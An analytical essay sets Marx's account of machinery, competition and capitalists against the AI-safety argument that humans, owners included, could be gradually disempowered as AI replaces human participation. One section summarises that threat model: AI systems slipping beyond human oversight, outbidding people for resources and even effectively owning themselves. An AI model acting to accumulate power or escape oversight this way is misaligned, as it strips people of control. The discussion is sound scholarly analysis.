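# Whether AI would disempower the owners of capital too: Marxist class analysis and the gradual disempowerment argument

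## What class analysis and the disempowerment argument say about owners

Class analysis explains conflict and power by people's relation to the means of production (the land, buildings, machines and materials used to produce things), and above all by who owns them. It goes back to Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels in the nineteenth century. Gradual disempowerment is a much newer idea from AI safety research. It means that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace human participation in them, without any sudden takeover.

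Marxist class analysis and the gradual disempowerment argument largely agree about what happens to workers when machines replace them, but they seem to differ about the people who own the machines. A Marxist would ordinarily expect owners to gain from automation at the workers' expense. According to the disempowerment argument, the influence of humans in general would decline, including that of owners.

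An owner is a person with legal title to productive assets, held directly or through shares. Economists mostly use "capital" to mean the stock of productive assets, while Marx used it to mean wealth that someone uses to make more wealth, so an unused loom is capital only in the economists' sense.

### Why machinery benefits its owner

In *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (1848), Marx and Engels described a society splitting into two great classes, which Engels defined in a note to the 1888 English edition. The bourgeoisie are the modern capitalists, who own the means of production and employ wage labour. The proletariat are the wage labourers, who own no means of production and so must sell their labour power to live. Class therefore depends on what people own rather than how much they earn. A well-paid engineer without assets is a proletarian, while a mill owner who is losing money remains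 a bourgeois until the business fails.

Labour power is the capacity to work, as distinct from the work itself. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx called the worker who sells it free "in the double sense". He is legally free to sell his labour power, and he sells it for a limited time, since selling it once and for all would make him a slave. He is also free of anything else to sell, so he has to look for work. Reuss (2020) similarly argues in *The Power of Capital*, a modern teaching text, that people without property need not work for any particular employer but have little alternative to working for some employer, and that owners can set terms accordingly. This holds even where many employers compete for workers.

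Marx used the example of a cotton spinner to show how the owner gains surplus value. The capitalist pays 20 shillings for cotton, 4 shillings for wear on the spindles and 3 shillings for a day of the spinner's labour power. Those 3 shillings buy the food and other goods the spinner needs for a day, which take six hours of labour to produce. But the spinner works twelve hours. Marx assumes that labour time determines value, so the spinner's work adds 6 shillings, and the yarn sells for 30. The capitalist has spent 27 shillings, and the remaining 3 are surplus value. He gains them without cheating anyone, because everything was bought and sold at its full value.

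Few economists today accept the labour theory of value behind these figures, but the conclusion may not depend on it. Reuss notes that radical economists with different theories of where wealth comes from still agree that capitalists appropriate wealth they do not produce.

Marx's spinner works under the capitalist's control, and the yarn belongs to the capitalist. One person, the mill owner, therefore holds the title, directs the work and receives the profit.

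Machinery is a way for owners to get more surplus value. It makes goods cheaper, including those that workers live on, so workers cover their own wage in less of the day and more of it goes to the owner. In the spinner's example, if his daily necessities took four hours of labour to produce instead of six, the unpaid part of his twelve-hour day would grow from six hours to eight.

Machinery also weakens workers' bargaining position. Marx wrote that once a machine can handle a tool, the workman whose skill lay in handling it becomes unsaleable, "like paper money thrown out of currency", and displaced workers then crowd into other trades and push down wages there. He thought some inventions served only to break strikes. His best evidence was the testimony of James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who had brought in self-acting tools because of the engineers' strikes of 1851. Nasmyth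 said the tools let him cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750 and that his profits rose considerably.

This does not mean that every owner wins. Between 1861 and 1868 the number of cotton factories in the United Kingdom fell from 2,887 to 2,549, while the industry gained about 1.6 million spindles and lost about 50,000 workers. Marx concluded from these figures that more productive machinery was in the hands of fewer capitalists. He and Engels had already written that small tradespeople and manufacturers sink into the proletariat because their capital is too small for the scale of modern industry. In their account, competition ruins some owners and drives the rest to keep accumulating, and other owners pick up what the ruined ones lose. They expected the workers whom industry had brought together to overthrow the last winners eventually, so even then the gains would pass from some people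 to other people.

Owners have political power as well as power in the factory. Marx and Engels called the government of the modern state "a committee for managing the common affairs of the whole bourgeoisie". Reuss gives a milder version, in which owners and managers can turn economic power into political power and use it for their common interests.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

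Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies and states serve ordinary people as well as they do. They call a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, and they apply the word to whole economies as well as to AI models. They think present-day societies are fairly well aligned, and that people keep them so in two ways. One is explicit action, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit, and they think it is more important. Economies, cultures and states cannot run without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and more or less willing to cooperate.

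*Gradual Disempowerment* uses the example of a cup of coffee. A consumer can buy one because her money makes it worthwhile for farmers, shippers and baristas to supply it, and she has that money mainly because she can do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI systems do the work instead, wages disappear, and so does the spending that guides what firms make. The paper expects a similar loss of human influence in culture, where AI systems could come to produce and pass on most of what people read and watch, and in states that no longer need their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers.

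Kulveit and colleagues point first to competition to explain why people would let this happen. A firm that hands work and decisions to AI systems will tend to beat one that does not. AI labour is also easy to multiply, since copying a trained system takes only computing power, and it does not carry the wage laws, safety standards and social contributions that apply to human employees. Expectations of automation can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect a skill to be automated stop investing in it, which makes employers need the AI system more. The firms that profit can spend their money on shaping policy and public opinion, which puts pressure on the state and the culture that people might turn to for protection.

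None of these steps requires an AI system to disobey anyone. Each system may do exactly what its operator asked while the overall outcome drifts away from what people want. The argument therefore differs from the more familiar scenarios in which a hostile AI seizes power. In *Position*, the version published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible. They reason from incentives and historical parallels and do not estimate how likely the outcome is.

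"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power, perhaps more than they have now, but their part in economic decisions shrinks as AI systems control more resources and make more of the choices. GDP would grow and life might be comfortable. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, although the economy looks rich by standard measures. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive because other customers pay better. The paper compares people in this condition to cattle on an industrial farm, housed and fed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

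### Where owners come into the argument

The reasoning about reliance works well for workers but not obviously for owners, whose influence never came from anyone's need for their labour. If wages fell to zero while output held up, the income would go, under existing law, to whoever owned the machines. The same collapse in wages that stripped a barista of her influence would make a shareholder richer, so the argument needs a further step to show that the shareholder would lose influence too.

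Kulveit and colleagues take that step in three sentences. They write that debate has often focused on AI concentrating power among a small group of humans, but that much of this power could also pass in practice to the AI systems, so that humans lose it. They think humans may be unable to oversee AI labour closely because it will probably be too fast, too large in scale and too complex to follow. Some AI systems, they add, may even effectively own themselves. The only support for each of the last two sentences is a citation to one online essay. They do not argue that concentration among a few people is the less likely outcome, or describe how it would lead to AI systems holding the power.

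"Gradual Disempowerment" also argues that companies with strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage against companies willing to cede substantial control, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". This explains why an owner might give up control without wanting to. Yet the owner of a company that cedes control profits from doing so. The paper allows for this in its passage on relative disempowerment, which says that people might still benefit from growth through capital ownership, government redistribution or a universal basic income while their role in decisions diminishes.

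"Gradual Disempowerment" makes two further, bleaker remarks in its survey of related work. It credits the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2018) with raising the possibility that humans become too weak to preserve property rights. It also gives two sentences to an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital is not enough to keep power in times of rapid technological growth.

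In one place, *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that owners would lose out, which is the question at issue. It suggests that governments or researchers track, among other statistics, an AI share of GDP "as a distinct category from either labor or capital". An accountant today would record whatever an AI system earns as the income of the company that runs it, and so ultimately of its shareholders. A separate AI share makes sense only if some of that income no longer belongs to the owners.

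Some of this brevity is reasonable, because the paper is about humanity and most people own little. But its conclusion is the permanent disempowerment of humanity at large, which includes owners, the people with the most means to resist.

### Five senses of being spared

Whether owners would escape depends on what they are supposed to keep. There are at least five candidates.

- Title: the law still recognises her as the holder of the asset, and a court would enforce her claim.
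- Income: the asset still lets her live at least as well as before, measured by what she can buy.
- Share: her holding is still the same fraction of all wealth.
- Control: her decisions still make a difference to how the asset is used, so that if she had wanted something else, something else would have happened.
- Power over the rules: she can still influence the laws of property, tax, inheritance and company government on which the other four depend.

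An owner's income can rise while her share of total wealth falls. The two are easy to confuse because they move together for most of an owner's life. Suppose her fortune grows by 5 per cent a year, after her spending, in an economy whose total wealth grows by 10 per cent. After twenty years she is more than two and a half times as rich, but her share of the total has fallen to about two fifths of what it was. She has good reason to feel spared, yet she is a clear case of relative disempowerment, at least if the wealth she has fallen behind belongs to AI systems and not to luckier humans.

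Four familiar figures show how far apart the senses can lie even without any AI.

| | Title | Income | Share | Control | Power over the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heir living from a trust | No, the trustees hold it | Yes | Depends on how the trustees invest | Little or none | A citizen's vote |
| Index-fund holder | To units in the fund | Yes | Roughly kept among listed companies | None, except to sell | A citizen's vote |
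| Landlord with one farm | Yes | Yes | Tiny, and falling if growth happens elsewhere | Yes, within the lease | A citizen's vote, perhaps a farmers' lobby |
| Constitutional monarch (crown property) | In form, usually without the right to sell | Yes, while parliament grants it | Whatever parliament allows | Hardly any | In form only |

When an heir's wealth is in a common-law trust, the trustees hold the legal title and she has an enforceable claim to the benefit, so she is not strictly an owner. If her trustees handed the portfolio to an AI system and it invested well, she might never find out. It is hard to say that she would have lost control, since she had none. Trust law and the judges who apply it protect her interest.

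The index-fund holder owns a small share of every company in the index, in proportion to its market value. This helps protect her in an upheaval, because she does not have to guess which companies will win. But her holding does not include firms that stay private, and it would not include wealth that AI systems held for themselves. The fund's managers cast the votes that come with the shares.

In their account of absolute disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues say that one way AI systems could make humans destitute is by outbidding them for land. That would be a disaster for tenants and for anyone who buys food, but landlords would collect the higher rent. Reuss describes how the owners of scarce farmland can require non-owners to hand over part of the proceeds of the crop, and the same reasoning applies if the bidder is an automated company. Scarcity can therefore make an owner destitute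 only in combination with something else, such as a court that no longer enforces her lease or a market in which nobody sells what she needs at any price. For owners, the remark about property rights in the survey of related work matters more than the pages on scarce resources.

Monarchs are the most encouraging example of living well without power, since several royal houses have kept their palaces for generations after they stopped governing. But human voters and their representatives chose to keep paying for them out of sentiment and tradition, which might not matter in an economy of AI systems.

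The two accounts conflict less than they first seemed to once these five senses are distinguished. When Marx said that machinery serves the capitalist, his evidence concerned income and share: Nasmyth's profits, and larger mills in fewer hands. His mill owner also has control, but his profit does not depend on exercising it in person. Marx illustrates this with a capitalist who claims to deserve a return for the labour of superintending the spinner, while his overlooker and manager "try to hide their smiles". Kulveit and colleagues argue that owners will not keep control, though they grant that income may survive. An index-fund holder in a fully automated economy could fit both descriptions if she were richer than ever but had no say in what her companies do.

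An owner who has no say individually still has something to lose. At present a human makes the decisions, whether a fund manager, a director or a chief executive, and owners acting together can in principle replace that person. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that no human would make the final decisions, or that the humans who did could no longer follow what they were approving.

The two accounts also divide the total differently, so "share" means something different in each. Marx divided it between owners and workers, so if wages fell to zero, the owners would have all of it. The disempowerment argument divides it between humans and AI systems, so an owner could take everything the workers used to get and still end up with a shrinking part of the total.

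The two arguments are hardest to reconcile on who has power over the rules. Marx and Engels thought that whoever dominates production will dominate the state. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by taxes on AI profits to have little reason to represent its citizens, because it no longer depends on their work for revenue. But those profits belong to the AI companies' shareholders, so the state has a reason to keep them content as long as they can still direct the companies or move them elsewhere. By the same reasoning, then, owners would gain influence over the state as other citizens lost it, unless the owners had already lost control of their companies.

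## How capital dominates capitalists in Marx's account

Marx thought that machinery enriches its owner, but he did not think the owner was free. *Capital* describes the capitalist in several places as carrying out a process that he did not design and cannot stop without ceasing to be a capitalist. If Marx is right, then well before anyone worried about AI, owners had lost some control to a system that nobody directs.

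### Capital personified

Marx begins by distinguishing two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes, a sequence Marx writes as C–M–C (commodity, money, commodity). A merchant buys cotton for £100 and resells it for £110, which Marx writes as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment. The peasant has a reason to stop once he has the clothes, because they satisfy a need. The merchant starts and ends with money, so his only purpose is to have more of it. Since £110 is a limited sum just as £100 was, whatever reason he had for enlarging the £100 applies equally to the £110. If he spends the money on himself, it is no longer capital in Marx's sense.

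The owner of money acts as a capitalist only in so far as his sole motive in using it is to gain more wealth. Marx calls him, in that role, "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". The term covers only what he does as the representative of his money, though an actual mill owner also has a family, tastes and perhaps a conscience. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx wrote that he dealt with individuals only as personifications of economic categories, and that he did not hold them responsible for relations of which they remain the products.

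Taken strictly, this is true by definition and does not show that anyone is unfree. An owner who lost interest in gain would stop counting as a capitalist, and she could sell the mill and live on the proceeds. To show a loss of freedom, Marx has to show that something prevents owners from dropping the role while keeping the mill, and he argues that competition does.

In the chapter that introduces personification, Marx calls value an *automatisches Subjekt*, an automatic subject, a phrase that later readers have emphasized. The English translation of 1887 softened it to "an automatically active character". Marx mockingly describes value passing from money into cotton and back into more money as though it moved by itself. He says it has an "occult quality" of adding to itself and lays golden eggs. He ends the chapter by saying that this is how capital appears at first sight in buying and selling.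 Later he attributes the increase to the spinner's unpaid hours, so he cannot have meant that value literally acts, but he did mean that nobody controls its movement. In a footnote he quotes two French proverbs, "No land without its lord" and "Money has no master", to contrast the landlord's personal power with the impersonal power of money.

"Capital dominates" is shorthand for a relation among people; Marx did not mean that machines rule them. He wrote in *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864*, a collection of his manuscripts, that a chair with a velvet cover can serve as a throne, but nothing in the chair itself makes it one. Spindles and cotton likewise become capital only where some people own them and others have to sell their labour power to the owners. The phrase leaves open which people dominate which, or whether any do.

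### Competition as a coercive law

In his chapter on the working day, Marx describes manufacturers who worked people, including children, into an early death. He says that this does not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist". Free competition, according to Marx, imposes the inherent laws of capitalist production on each capitalist as "external coercive laws". He compares this to a stock-market swindle in which everyone knows the crash must come and each person hopes it will fall on his neighbour. Owners as a group would seem to benefit from a healthy workforce, since exhausted workers need replacing sooner, but an owner who shortens the day bears the whole cost himself and shares any benefit with the rest of the trade.

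The pressure was stronger in some trades than in others. Marx quotes the Sandersons, a family of steelmakers, on why their works ran through the night. They said that stopping would leave expensive machinery idle half the time and force them to double their premises and plant to make the same amount of steel. Marx asks why they should expect a privilege that other manufacturers, who worked only by day, did without. E. F. Sanderson answered that furnaces are a special case, because keeping them hot overnight wastes fuel and letting them cool wastes time. Whole trades evidently survived without night work, so what an owner presented as a necessity could be partly a matter of cost.

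Marx states the law more generally in the chapter on accumulation. Competition compels the capitalist "to keep constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it", and he can extend it only by putting profits back into the business. A miser hoards by temperament, but Marx says the same passion in the capitalist is the effect of a social mechanism "of which he is but one of the wheels". Even an owner who would be content to keep his mill the same size has to reinvest, because the amount of capital a mill needs keeps rising.

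In the chapter on relative surplus value, Marx says the pressure on capitalists ultimately comes from the laws inherent in capitalist production, not from competition. These laws act through competition and become each capitalist's conscious motives. Marx compares competition to the apparent motions of the planets, which only someone who knows their real motions can understand.

If the pressure on capitalists comes from competition, an owner without competitors could do as she liked, but if competition only passes on a drive that belongs to capital itself, even a monopolist would be bound by it. Marx leaned towards the second view, but the only mechanism he worked out in detail is rivals underselling each other.

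### A producer who doubles his output

Marx supposes that an hour's labour adds sixpence of value, so a twelve-hour day adds 6 shillings (a shilling was twelve pence). In that day a worker makes 12 articles. Each article uses up sixpence of materials and equipment and gains sixpence of value from the labour, so it sells for a shilling. The owner pays the worker 5 of the 6 shillings added and keeps 1.

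One owner then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. Each still uses up sixpence of materials and equipment, but the day's 6 shillings of new value now spread over twice as many articles, at threepence each. The individual value of his article, which reflects the labour that it costs under his own method, is therefore ninepence. Its social value is still a shilling, because social value depends on the labour that the trade normally needs, and the rest of the trade works in the old way. (In the third volume of *Capital* Marx uses the term market value.)

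The capitalist would gain an extra threepence on each article if he could sell at a shilling, but he has twice as many to sell and must lower his price to find buyers. Marx has him charge tenpence, which is above the individual value and below the social value. He now takes in 20 shillings a day, spends 12 on materials and equipment and 5 on wages, and keeps 3 instead of 1. The additional 2 shillings come from the extra penny he makes on each of the 24 articles.

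Marx's numbers imply that a rival who keeps the old method will lose money, though Marx does not do this calculation himself. If the rival has to match the price of tenpence, he takes in 10 shillings a day for the 12 articles each worker makes. His costs are still 11 shillings, so he loses a shilling a day on every worker. He has to adopt the new method or close. Once the whole trade has adopted it, the social value falls to ninepence and the innovator's extra profit disappears.

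| Per worker per day | Old method, price 12d | Innovator alone, price 10d | Rival on old method, price 10d | Everyone on new method, price 9d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Sales | 12s | 20s | 10s | 18s |
| Materials and equipment | 6s | 12s | 6s | 12s |
| Wage | 5s | 5s | 5s | 5s |
| Left for the owner | 1s | 3s | loss of 1s | 1s |

The innovator ends up with the same profit of one shilling a day, but he now has to spend 17 shillings a day to make it instead of 11. He cannot go back to the old method because, with the price at ninepence, it would lose him 2 shillings a day. Marx found the same idea in a 1720 pamphlet on the East India trade, whose author says of a neighbour with a labour-saving method, "I must contrive to sell as cheap as he".

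Owners as a group may still gain if the article that has become cheaper is one workers live on. Marx supposes in the same chapter that cheaper necessities lower a day's wage from 5 shillings to 3. An average employer then keeps 3 shillings a day, as much as the innovator made while he was ahead of everyone else. A manufacturer who finds a cheaper way to make shirts contributes to lower wages even if he is only trying to sell more shirts. Competition thus removes each owner's advantage over the others while increasing what owners take from workers.

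An economist who rejects the labour theory of value can treat the shilling and the ninepence as the cost of an article including a normal profit, without changing the sequence of events. The example depends on rivals being able to copy the method and on buyers not caring whose article they get. A patent or a well-kept secret would let the innovator keep his 3 shillings for longer, and he would be freer to spend some of the money on shorter hours or anything else he cared about.

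### How one capitalist ruins many

Some rivals will not be able to pay for the new method, and existing capital will move into fewer hands. Marx called this centralisation and distinguished it from accumulation, in which an owner's capital grows because he reinvests his profits. Centralisation can happen even if the total amount of capital stays the same.

In the chapter of *Capital Volume One* on the historical tendency of accumulation, Marx writes that the first people to lose their property were peasants and craftsmen who worked with their own land and tools. After capitalists replaced these small producers, he writes, "one capitalist always kills many," meaning that capitalists began to lose their own property to each other.

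Marx had held some version of this view for over twenty years. He wrote in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844* that competition necessarily ends with capital in a few hands, and so restores monopoly "in a more terrible form". *Capital Vol. III Part III*, which Engels edited from Marx's drafts, later added that the rate of profit falls as production becomes more mechanised, and that this fall hastens the expropriation of the smaller capitalists.

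The worked example shows why Marx expected the rate of profit to fall and why it need not. When everyone has adopted the new method, the owner still makes 1 shilling a day, but on an outlay of 17 shillings instead of 11, so his return drops from about 9 per cent to about 6. But if wages then fell to 3 shillings, he would make 3 shillings on an outlay of 15, a return of 20 per cent. Marx discussed such offsetting forces, and economists still argue about whether the rate of profit has to fall in the long run. Small firms can fail without any general fall in profits, as the rival who loses a shilling a day does.

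Centralisation is the harshest thing that competition does to owners, but the claim that competition rules them all is weakest for those who win. An owner who has ruined his rivals no longer has to match anyone's price of tenpence. Marx thought that centralisation in a given society would reach its limit only when a single capitalist or company held all the capital, but he did not ask what would still compel that owner to accumulate. By the logic of the example, nothing would. Short of that limit, the pressure may continue, since a few large firms can compete as hard as many small ones.

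### Under the yoke, and comfortable there

Marx came closest to equating the capitalist's position with the worker's in "Results of the Direct Production Process", a draft chapter from the 1860s that he left out of *Capital*. He writes there that the capitalist only performs the functions of capital "with consciousness and will". The capitalist spends his working life trying to make a sum of money larger, which Marx calls "an utterly miserable and abstract content". This purpose makes him appear "just as much under the yoke of the capital-relation as is the worker", though "from a different angle".

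Marx compares the situation to religion. People invent gods and then bow to them, and in the factory, what workers have made becomes a power over them once it belongs to someone else as capital. On this view, the capitalist has authority in the mill because he owns what earlier workers produced. That authority is not really personal, since he uses it as the growth of his capital requires.

But on the same page Marx writes that the capitalist finds "absolute satisfaction" in the process, while the worker is its victim, experiences it as enslavement and rebels against it. He concludes that the worker therefore stands higher than the capitalist. Elsewhere in the chapter, the capitalist makes the workers keep up at least the normal intensity, prevents them from wasting cotton and tries to make the working day as long as possible, while nobody supervises him in this way. He loses money if the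 business fails, but Marx has little sympathy, writing that the capitalist bears this risk only because he has "usurped possession of the means of production".

Marx and Engels had made much the same contrast in *The Holy Family* (1845). They wrote that the propertied class and the proletariat share a condition of self-estrangement, in which people face their own powers and products as something alien. The proletariat feels destroyed by this condition, while the propertied class feels at ease because it takes the estranged power for its own. Philosophers dispute whether someone content in this way counts as dominated. Marx and Engels also inferred from the contrast who was likely to resist. Owners who mistake the system's power for their own have no obvious reason to fight the system, even if it leaves them little choice.

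Capitalists are also well paid. Marx quotes a Dr Aikin, who wrote in 1795 that Manchester's early manufacturers had worked hard and lived plainly, but that "expense and luxury" had made great progress in the last thirty years of the century. Before the rise of machinery, a manufacturer at the public house spent no more than sixpence on punch and a penny on tobacco. Marx thought the capitalist changes as he grows richer and "ceases to be the mere incarnation of capital". He begins to enjoy himself, and some display even becomes a business necessity because it helps him get credit.

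Accumulation need not cut into this enjoyment. In one of Marx's illustrations, capitalists reinvest 80 per cent of their surplus value and consume the rest. If the surplus doubles from £1,500 to £3,000, the amount they reinvest rises from £1,200 to £2,400, and the amount they consume rises from £300 to £600. Competition may determine roughly how much an owner has to reinvest, but he can still live better every year if his surplus grows. Marx also says that the capitalist alone decides how to divide the surplus, and calls the decision "his deliberate act". This is in tension with his description of the capitalist as a wheel in the social mechanism. The two claims are consistent if competition sets a minimum that the owner must reinvest and he is free to use the rest as he likes.

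### Whether class or the market comes first

Readers of Marx disagree about which of these passages is fundamental. On the older and more familiar reading, capital's power is the power of one class of people over another, and competition is a conflict among the people who benefit from that power. The *Manifesto* fits this reading most naturally, since it describes government as managing the common affairs of the bourgeoisie.

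Moishe Postone, a historian and social theorist, rejected that reading in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993). He argued that domination in capitalism is, at its most basic, the domination of everyone by abstract social structures, not of some people by others. People create and maintain these structures through their own labour. He described the structures' dynamic as a treadmill, which the productivity example illustrates. A day's labour adds 6 shillings of value when it yields 12 articles, and still adds 6 shillings once the whole trade makes 24. Everyone has to reach the new level of output just to stay where they were. Postone did not deny that classes are in conflict, but he thought their conflict takes place within this dynamic and does not explain why it exists.

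Michael Heinrich, a German political scientist, gives a plainer version in *An Introduction to the Three Volumes of Karl Marx's Capital* (published in German in 2004). He stresses that competition compels capitalists to pursue profit, so criticizing their greed misses the point, but he does not claim that they suffer from the arrangement as workers do. Arash Abazari reads Marx together with Hegel's logic in *Hegel's Ontology of Power* (2020). He argues that power relations underlie the freedom and equality people have as buyers and sellers, and that this power is structural and does not depend on anyone's wish to dominate.

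Søren Mau's *Mute Compulsion* (2023) is the most helpful of these books on the position of owners, because Mau traces capital's power to two kinds of relation together and reduces neither to the other. The vertical relation is between the people who control the means of production and the people who depend on them. The horizontal relations are those in which firms compete with firms and workers with workers.

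Marx isolates the vertical relation, between workers and capitalists, in one passage. He imagines three capitalists, one with money, another with means of production and a third with food and other necessities. The worker takes wages from the first and buys his food from the third. Marx argues that it makes no difference to the worker that they are separate people, because together they hold everything he needs to work and live. He would still depend on them even if they never competed with one another.

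Owners' power over workers and the market's pressure on sellers can each exist without the other, as two imaginary economies show. In the first, a single company owns every farm, shop and factory. It has no competitors, but people without property still have to work for it on its terms because it owns what they need. In the second, there are no capitalists, only workers' cooperatives that sell to the public. If one cooperative doubles its output and cuts its price, the members of the others have to do the same or find other work. This market pressure would fall on anyone who has to sell in order to survive.

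In an actual capitalist economy, capital dominates capitalists as well as workers in the sense that Postone emphasises, through the market, but workers are also subject to the power of owners. Owners can also pass much of the market's pressure on to workers, since an employer who has to match a lower price can cut wages or lengthen the working day. Postone might reply that without production for the market there would be no capitalist class to have power over workers. That may be true, but explaining where the owners' power comes from does not show that they lack it.

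### What the capitalist loses and what he keeps

Marx's capitalist keeps legal ownership of his capital for as long as he stays solvent. Competition bankrupts some owners, and others legally acquire their assets, so no one's property rights are challenged. The survivors keep their income and usually increase it. Their share of total wealth also grows, at the expense of both workers and the owners they have ruined.

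Owners also keep a good deal of power over the rules, though they hold it jointly. Marx records that in 1844 manufacturers persuaded the House of Commons to lower the minimum age for factory children from nine to eight. They could not stop the Factory Acts as a whole, and no single manufacturer could have suspended competition in his own trade.

Even a capitalist who beats his competitors loses part of his control. His orders count inside the mill, at least until managers take over giving them. But in a competitive trade, a decision that raises his costs makes a difference only for a while. If he alone adopts a ten-hour day while his rivals work twelve, they eventually undersell him, and the mill goes back to twelve hours under a new owner. He can still decide matters that do not raise his costs, and he can spend any profit he does not need to reinvest as he likes.

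## Whether rule by no one counts as domination

Political philosophers disagree about whether competition dominates Marx's mill owner or only deprives him of some options, such as running his mill on a ten-hour day. Wealth may make up for lost options, but domination is more serious, because philosophers who use the term compare it to slavery, which a comfortable life does not end.

Most of them belong to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome. Philip Pettit defines domination as subjection to arbitrary power, meaning power that fails to track the interests of the people under it. Others describe it as subjection to an unchecked will. Samuel Arnold, in *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*, asks whether anything forces the holder of power to track those interests. Nothing forces a slave's master to do so, and even a slave whose master never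 hits him has to keep the master in a good mood. A university library can fine its readers and refuse them books, but it does not dominate them, because its staff have to follow public rules that serve the readers, and readers can complain if the staff break those rules.

### Owners as dominators

In *The Capitalist Cage* (2020), Nicholas Vrousalis argues that owners dominate workers simply by being owners. He imagines a cookshop whose owner hires a cook who owns no property, sells what she makes, pays her half the money and keeps the rest. Even if the owner is decent and the cook enjoys her work, Vrousalis thinks the owner still dominates her, because she can cook only with his permission and only for as long as he makes enough profit.

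Vrousalis adds a third party to this pair, the "regulator", meaning any person, role or norm that upholds the relation. A man who finds a woman in a pit and charges an extortionate price to pull her out dominates her, but he might have done the same to a man. If someone pushes only women into pits, the domination becomes structural. Under capitalism, the main regulator is the state, which enforces the cookshop owner's property rights. Vrousalis counts market norms as regulators too.

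Regulators limit what owners can do, but Vrousalis denies that this makes owners unfree as dominators. A prison also constrains how its guards act, but that doesn't make them prisoners. In his view, people who say that a structure dominates everyone confuse the conditions that make domination possible with the people who dominate. The claim covers owners only in their role as dominators, since a guard could still be at the mercy of the prison governor.

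Alex Gourevitch starts from the property system and reaches a similar conclusion about workers. In *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work* (2013), he revives the view of nineteenth-century "labor republicans" who wanted cooperative production to replace wage labour. He argues that owners dominate by intentionally supporting a legal order that leaves other people no reasonable choice but to work for some owner or other.

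Arnold grants that competition leaves owners little discretion over wages or the pace of work, but he argues that they still dominate their workers. On his definition, an owner dominates his workers if nothing forces him to use his power in their interests, and this remains true when competition forces him to use it against them. Owners can also use their power in ways that competition does not require, such as harassing staff or sending them to fetch dry-cleaning.

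### A market that dominates owners too

William Clare Roberts, a political theorist who reads Marx as a republican, thinks that owners are dominated too. In Truthout's *Dismantling Domination*, an interview about his book *Marx's Inferno*, he describes domination as being subject to the whims or caprice of others. Anyone who lives by selling is in this position, because his livelihood depends on strangers who never consult him and owe him no reasons for their choices. Roberts adds that the market makes people irresponsible. An owner who must match his rivals' working hours cannot act on his own view of what is right, so nobody is accountable for the result.

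Alyssa Battistoni distinguishes "market rule" from "class rule" in her book *Free Gifts* (2025). According to a review published by Resilience, she argues that markets combine people's decisions "in ways that defy both individual and collective control". In an interview (Horgan 2026, *Alyssa Battistoni*), she says that people devalue nature because the daily workings of capitalist society compel them to, and that correcting their attitudes would not be enough. By the same reasoning, an owner with better attitudes would still be compelled. Søren Mau likewise holds that the market dominates capitalists.

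In *Marx's Inferno*, an essay named after Roberts's book, Ben Burgis objects that market dynamics produce capitalism only when the workforce has no property. His objection counts against a theory of capitalism based on the market alone, but it does not show that owners escape the market's domination.

Arnold defines power as something one party has over another, and competition is not a party. The rest of Arnold's definition might seem to support Roberts, since competition gets the mill owner to keep longer hours than he would like, and nothing makes competition track his interests. The dispute is therefore about whether domination needs a dominator.

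### Cordelli's "rule of none"

Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, thinks rule by no one does count as domination. She rejects both the claim that owners always dominate and the claim that the market dominates everyone. She set out her case in *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?* (2025) and developed it in *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, a lecture at the Collège de France in May 2026.

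Cordelli argues against Vrousalis that owning machines does not by itself give anyone control over workers. The owner can keep producing only if the machines attract investment, which depends on what investors expect the machines to earn. She calls valuing assets by their expected profits "capitalization". When the US Federal Reserve sharply raised interest rates in the early 1980s to bring down inflation, investors held on to their money, factories across the industrial Midwest closed, and about 2 million jobs disappeared. The plants were as productive as before and the workers just as willing to work. Conversely, investors valued the ride-hailing company Lyft at $15 billion in 2019, although it was making losses and did not own its cars.

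No owner commands this process, so Cordelli concludes that owners, unlike slave masters, do not always dominate. A master's legal title alone gives him power over the slave, but a factory owner's title gives him power over workers only while the factory is worth running.

This shows that owners can lose their power over workers, but not that they lack it while their businesses are running. In one of Arnold's examples, a supplier has the only stock of a medicine for miles around and can make a patient do almost anything by threatening to withhold it. The supplier does not control the illness that makes the medicine valuable, and a new treatment could ruin him tomorrow, but until then he has power over the patient. In the same way, a cookshop owner can dismiss the cook today even if her bank might call in her loan next year.

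Cordelli's argument is more relevant to what owners themselves depend on. She considers a broader definition, on which people are dominated if they depend on others' cooperation to meet their needs and cannot make those others take account of their interests. Everyone then counts as dominated, including a New York rentier, because even she relies on financial markets that she cannot direct. She is dominated even if she is unlikely to lose her income, just as a slave is dominated even if a kind master is unlikely to beat him. Cordelli thinks most republicans would reject the conclusion that everyone is dominated, though Roberts accepts it.

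Cordelli argues that investors are not a collective agent, which counts against the view that they control investment as a class even if no single owner does. They have no procedure for making decisions together, and copying one another is not coordination. They compete for returns instead of trying to maximise them for the whole class. It is also unclear who belongs to the class, since a worker's savings may depend on an asset manager's success. Investors don't always respond alike either. For example, a climate law that frightens the owners of oil wells may raise the value of someone else's wind farms.

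Investors also act under pressure. Cordelli writes that "the mode of investment rules, not the investors." If investors have to cut labour costs to survive, Cordelli says, the people affected are not subject to the investors' whim, because both groups are subject to the market.

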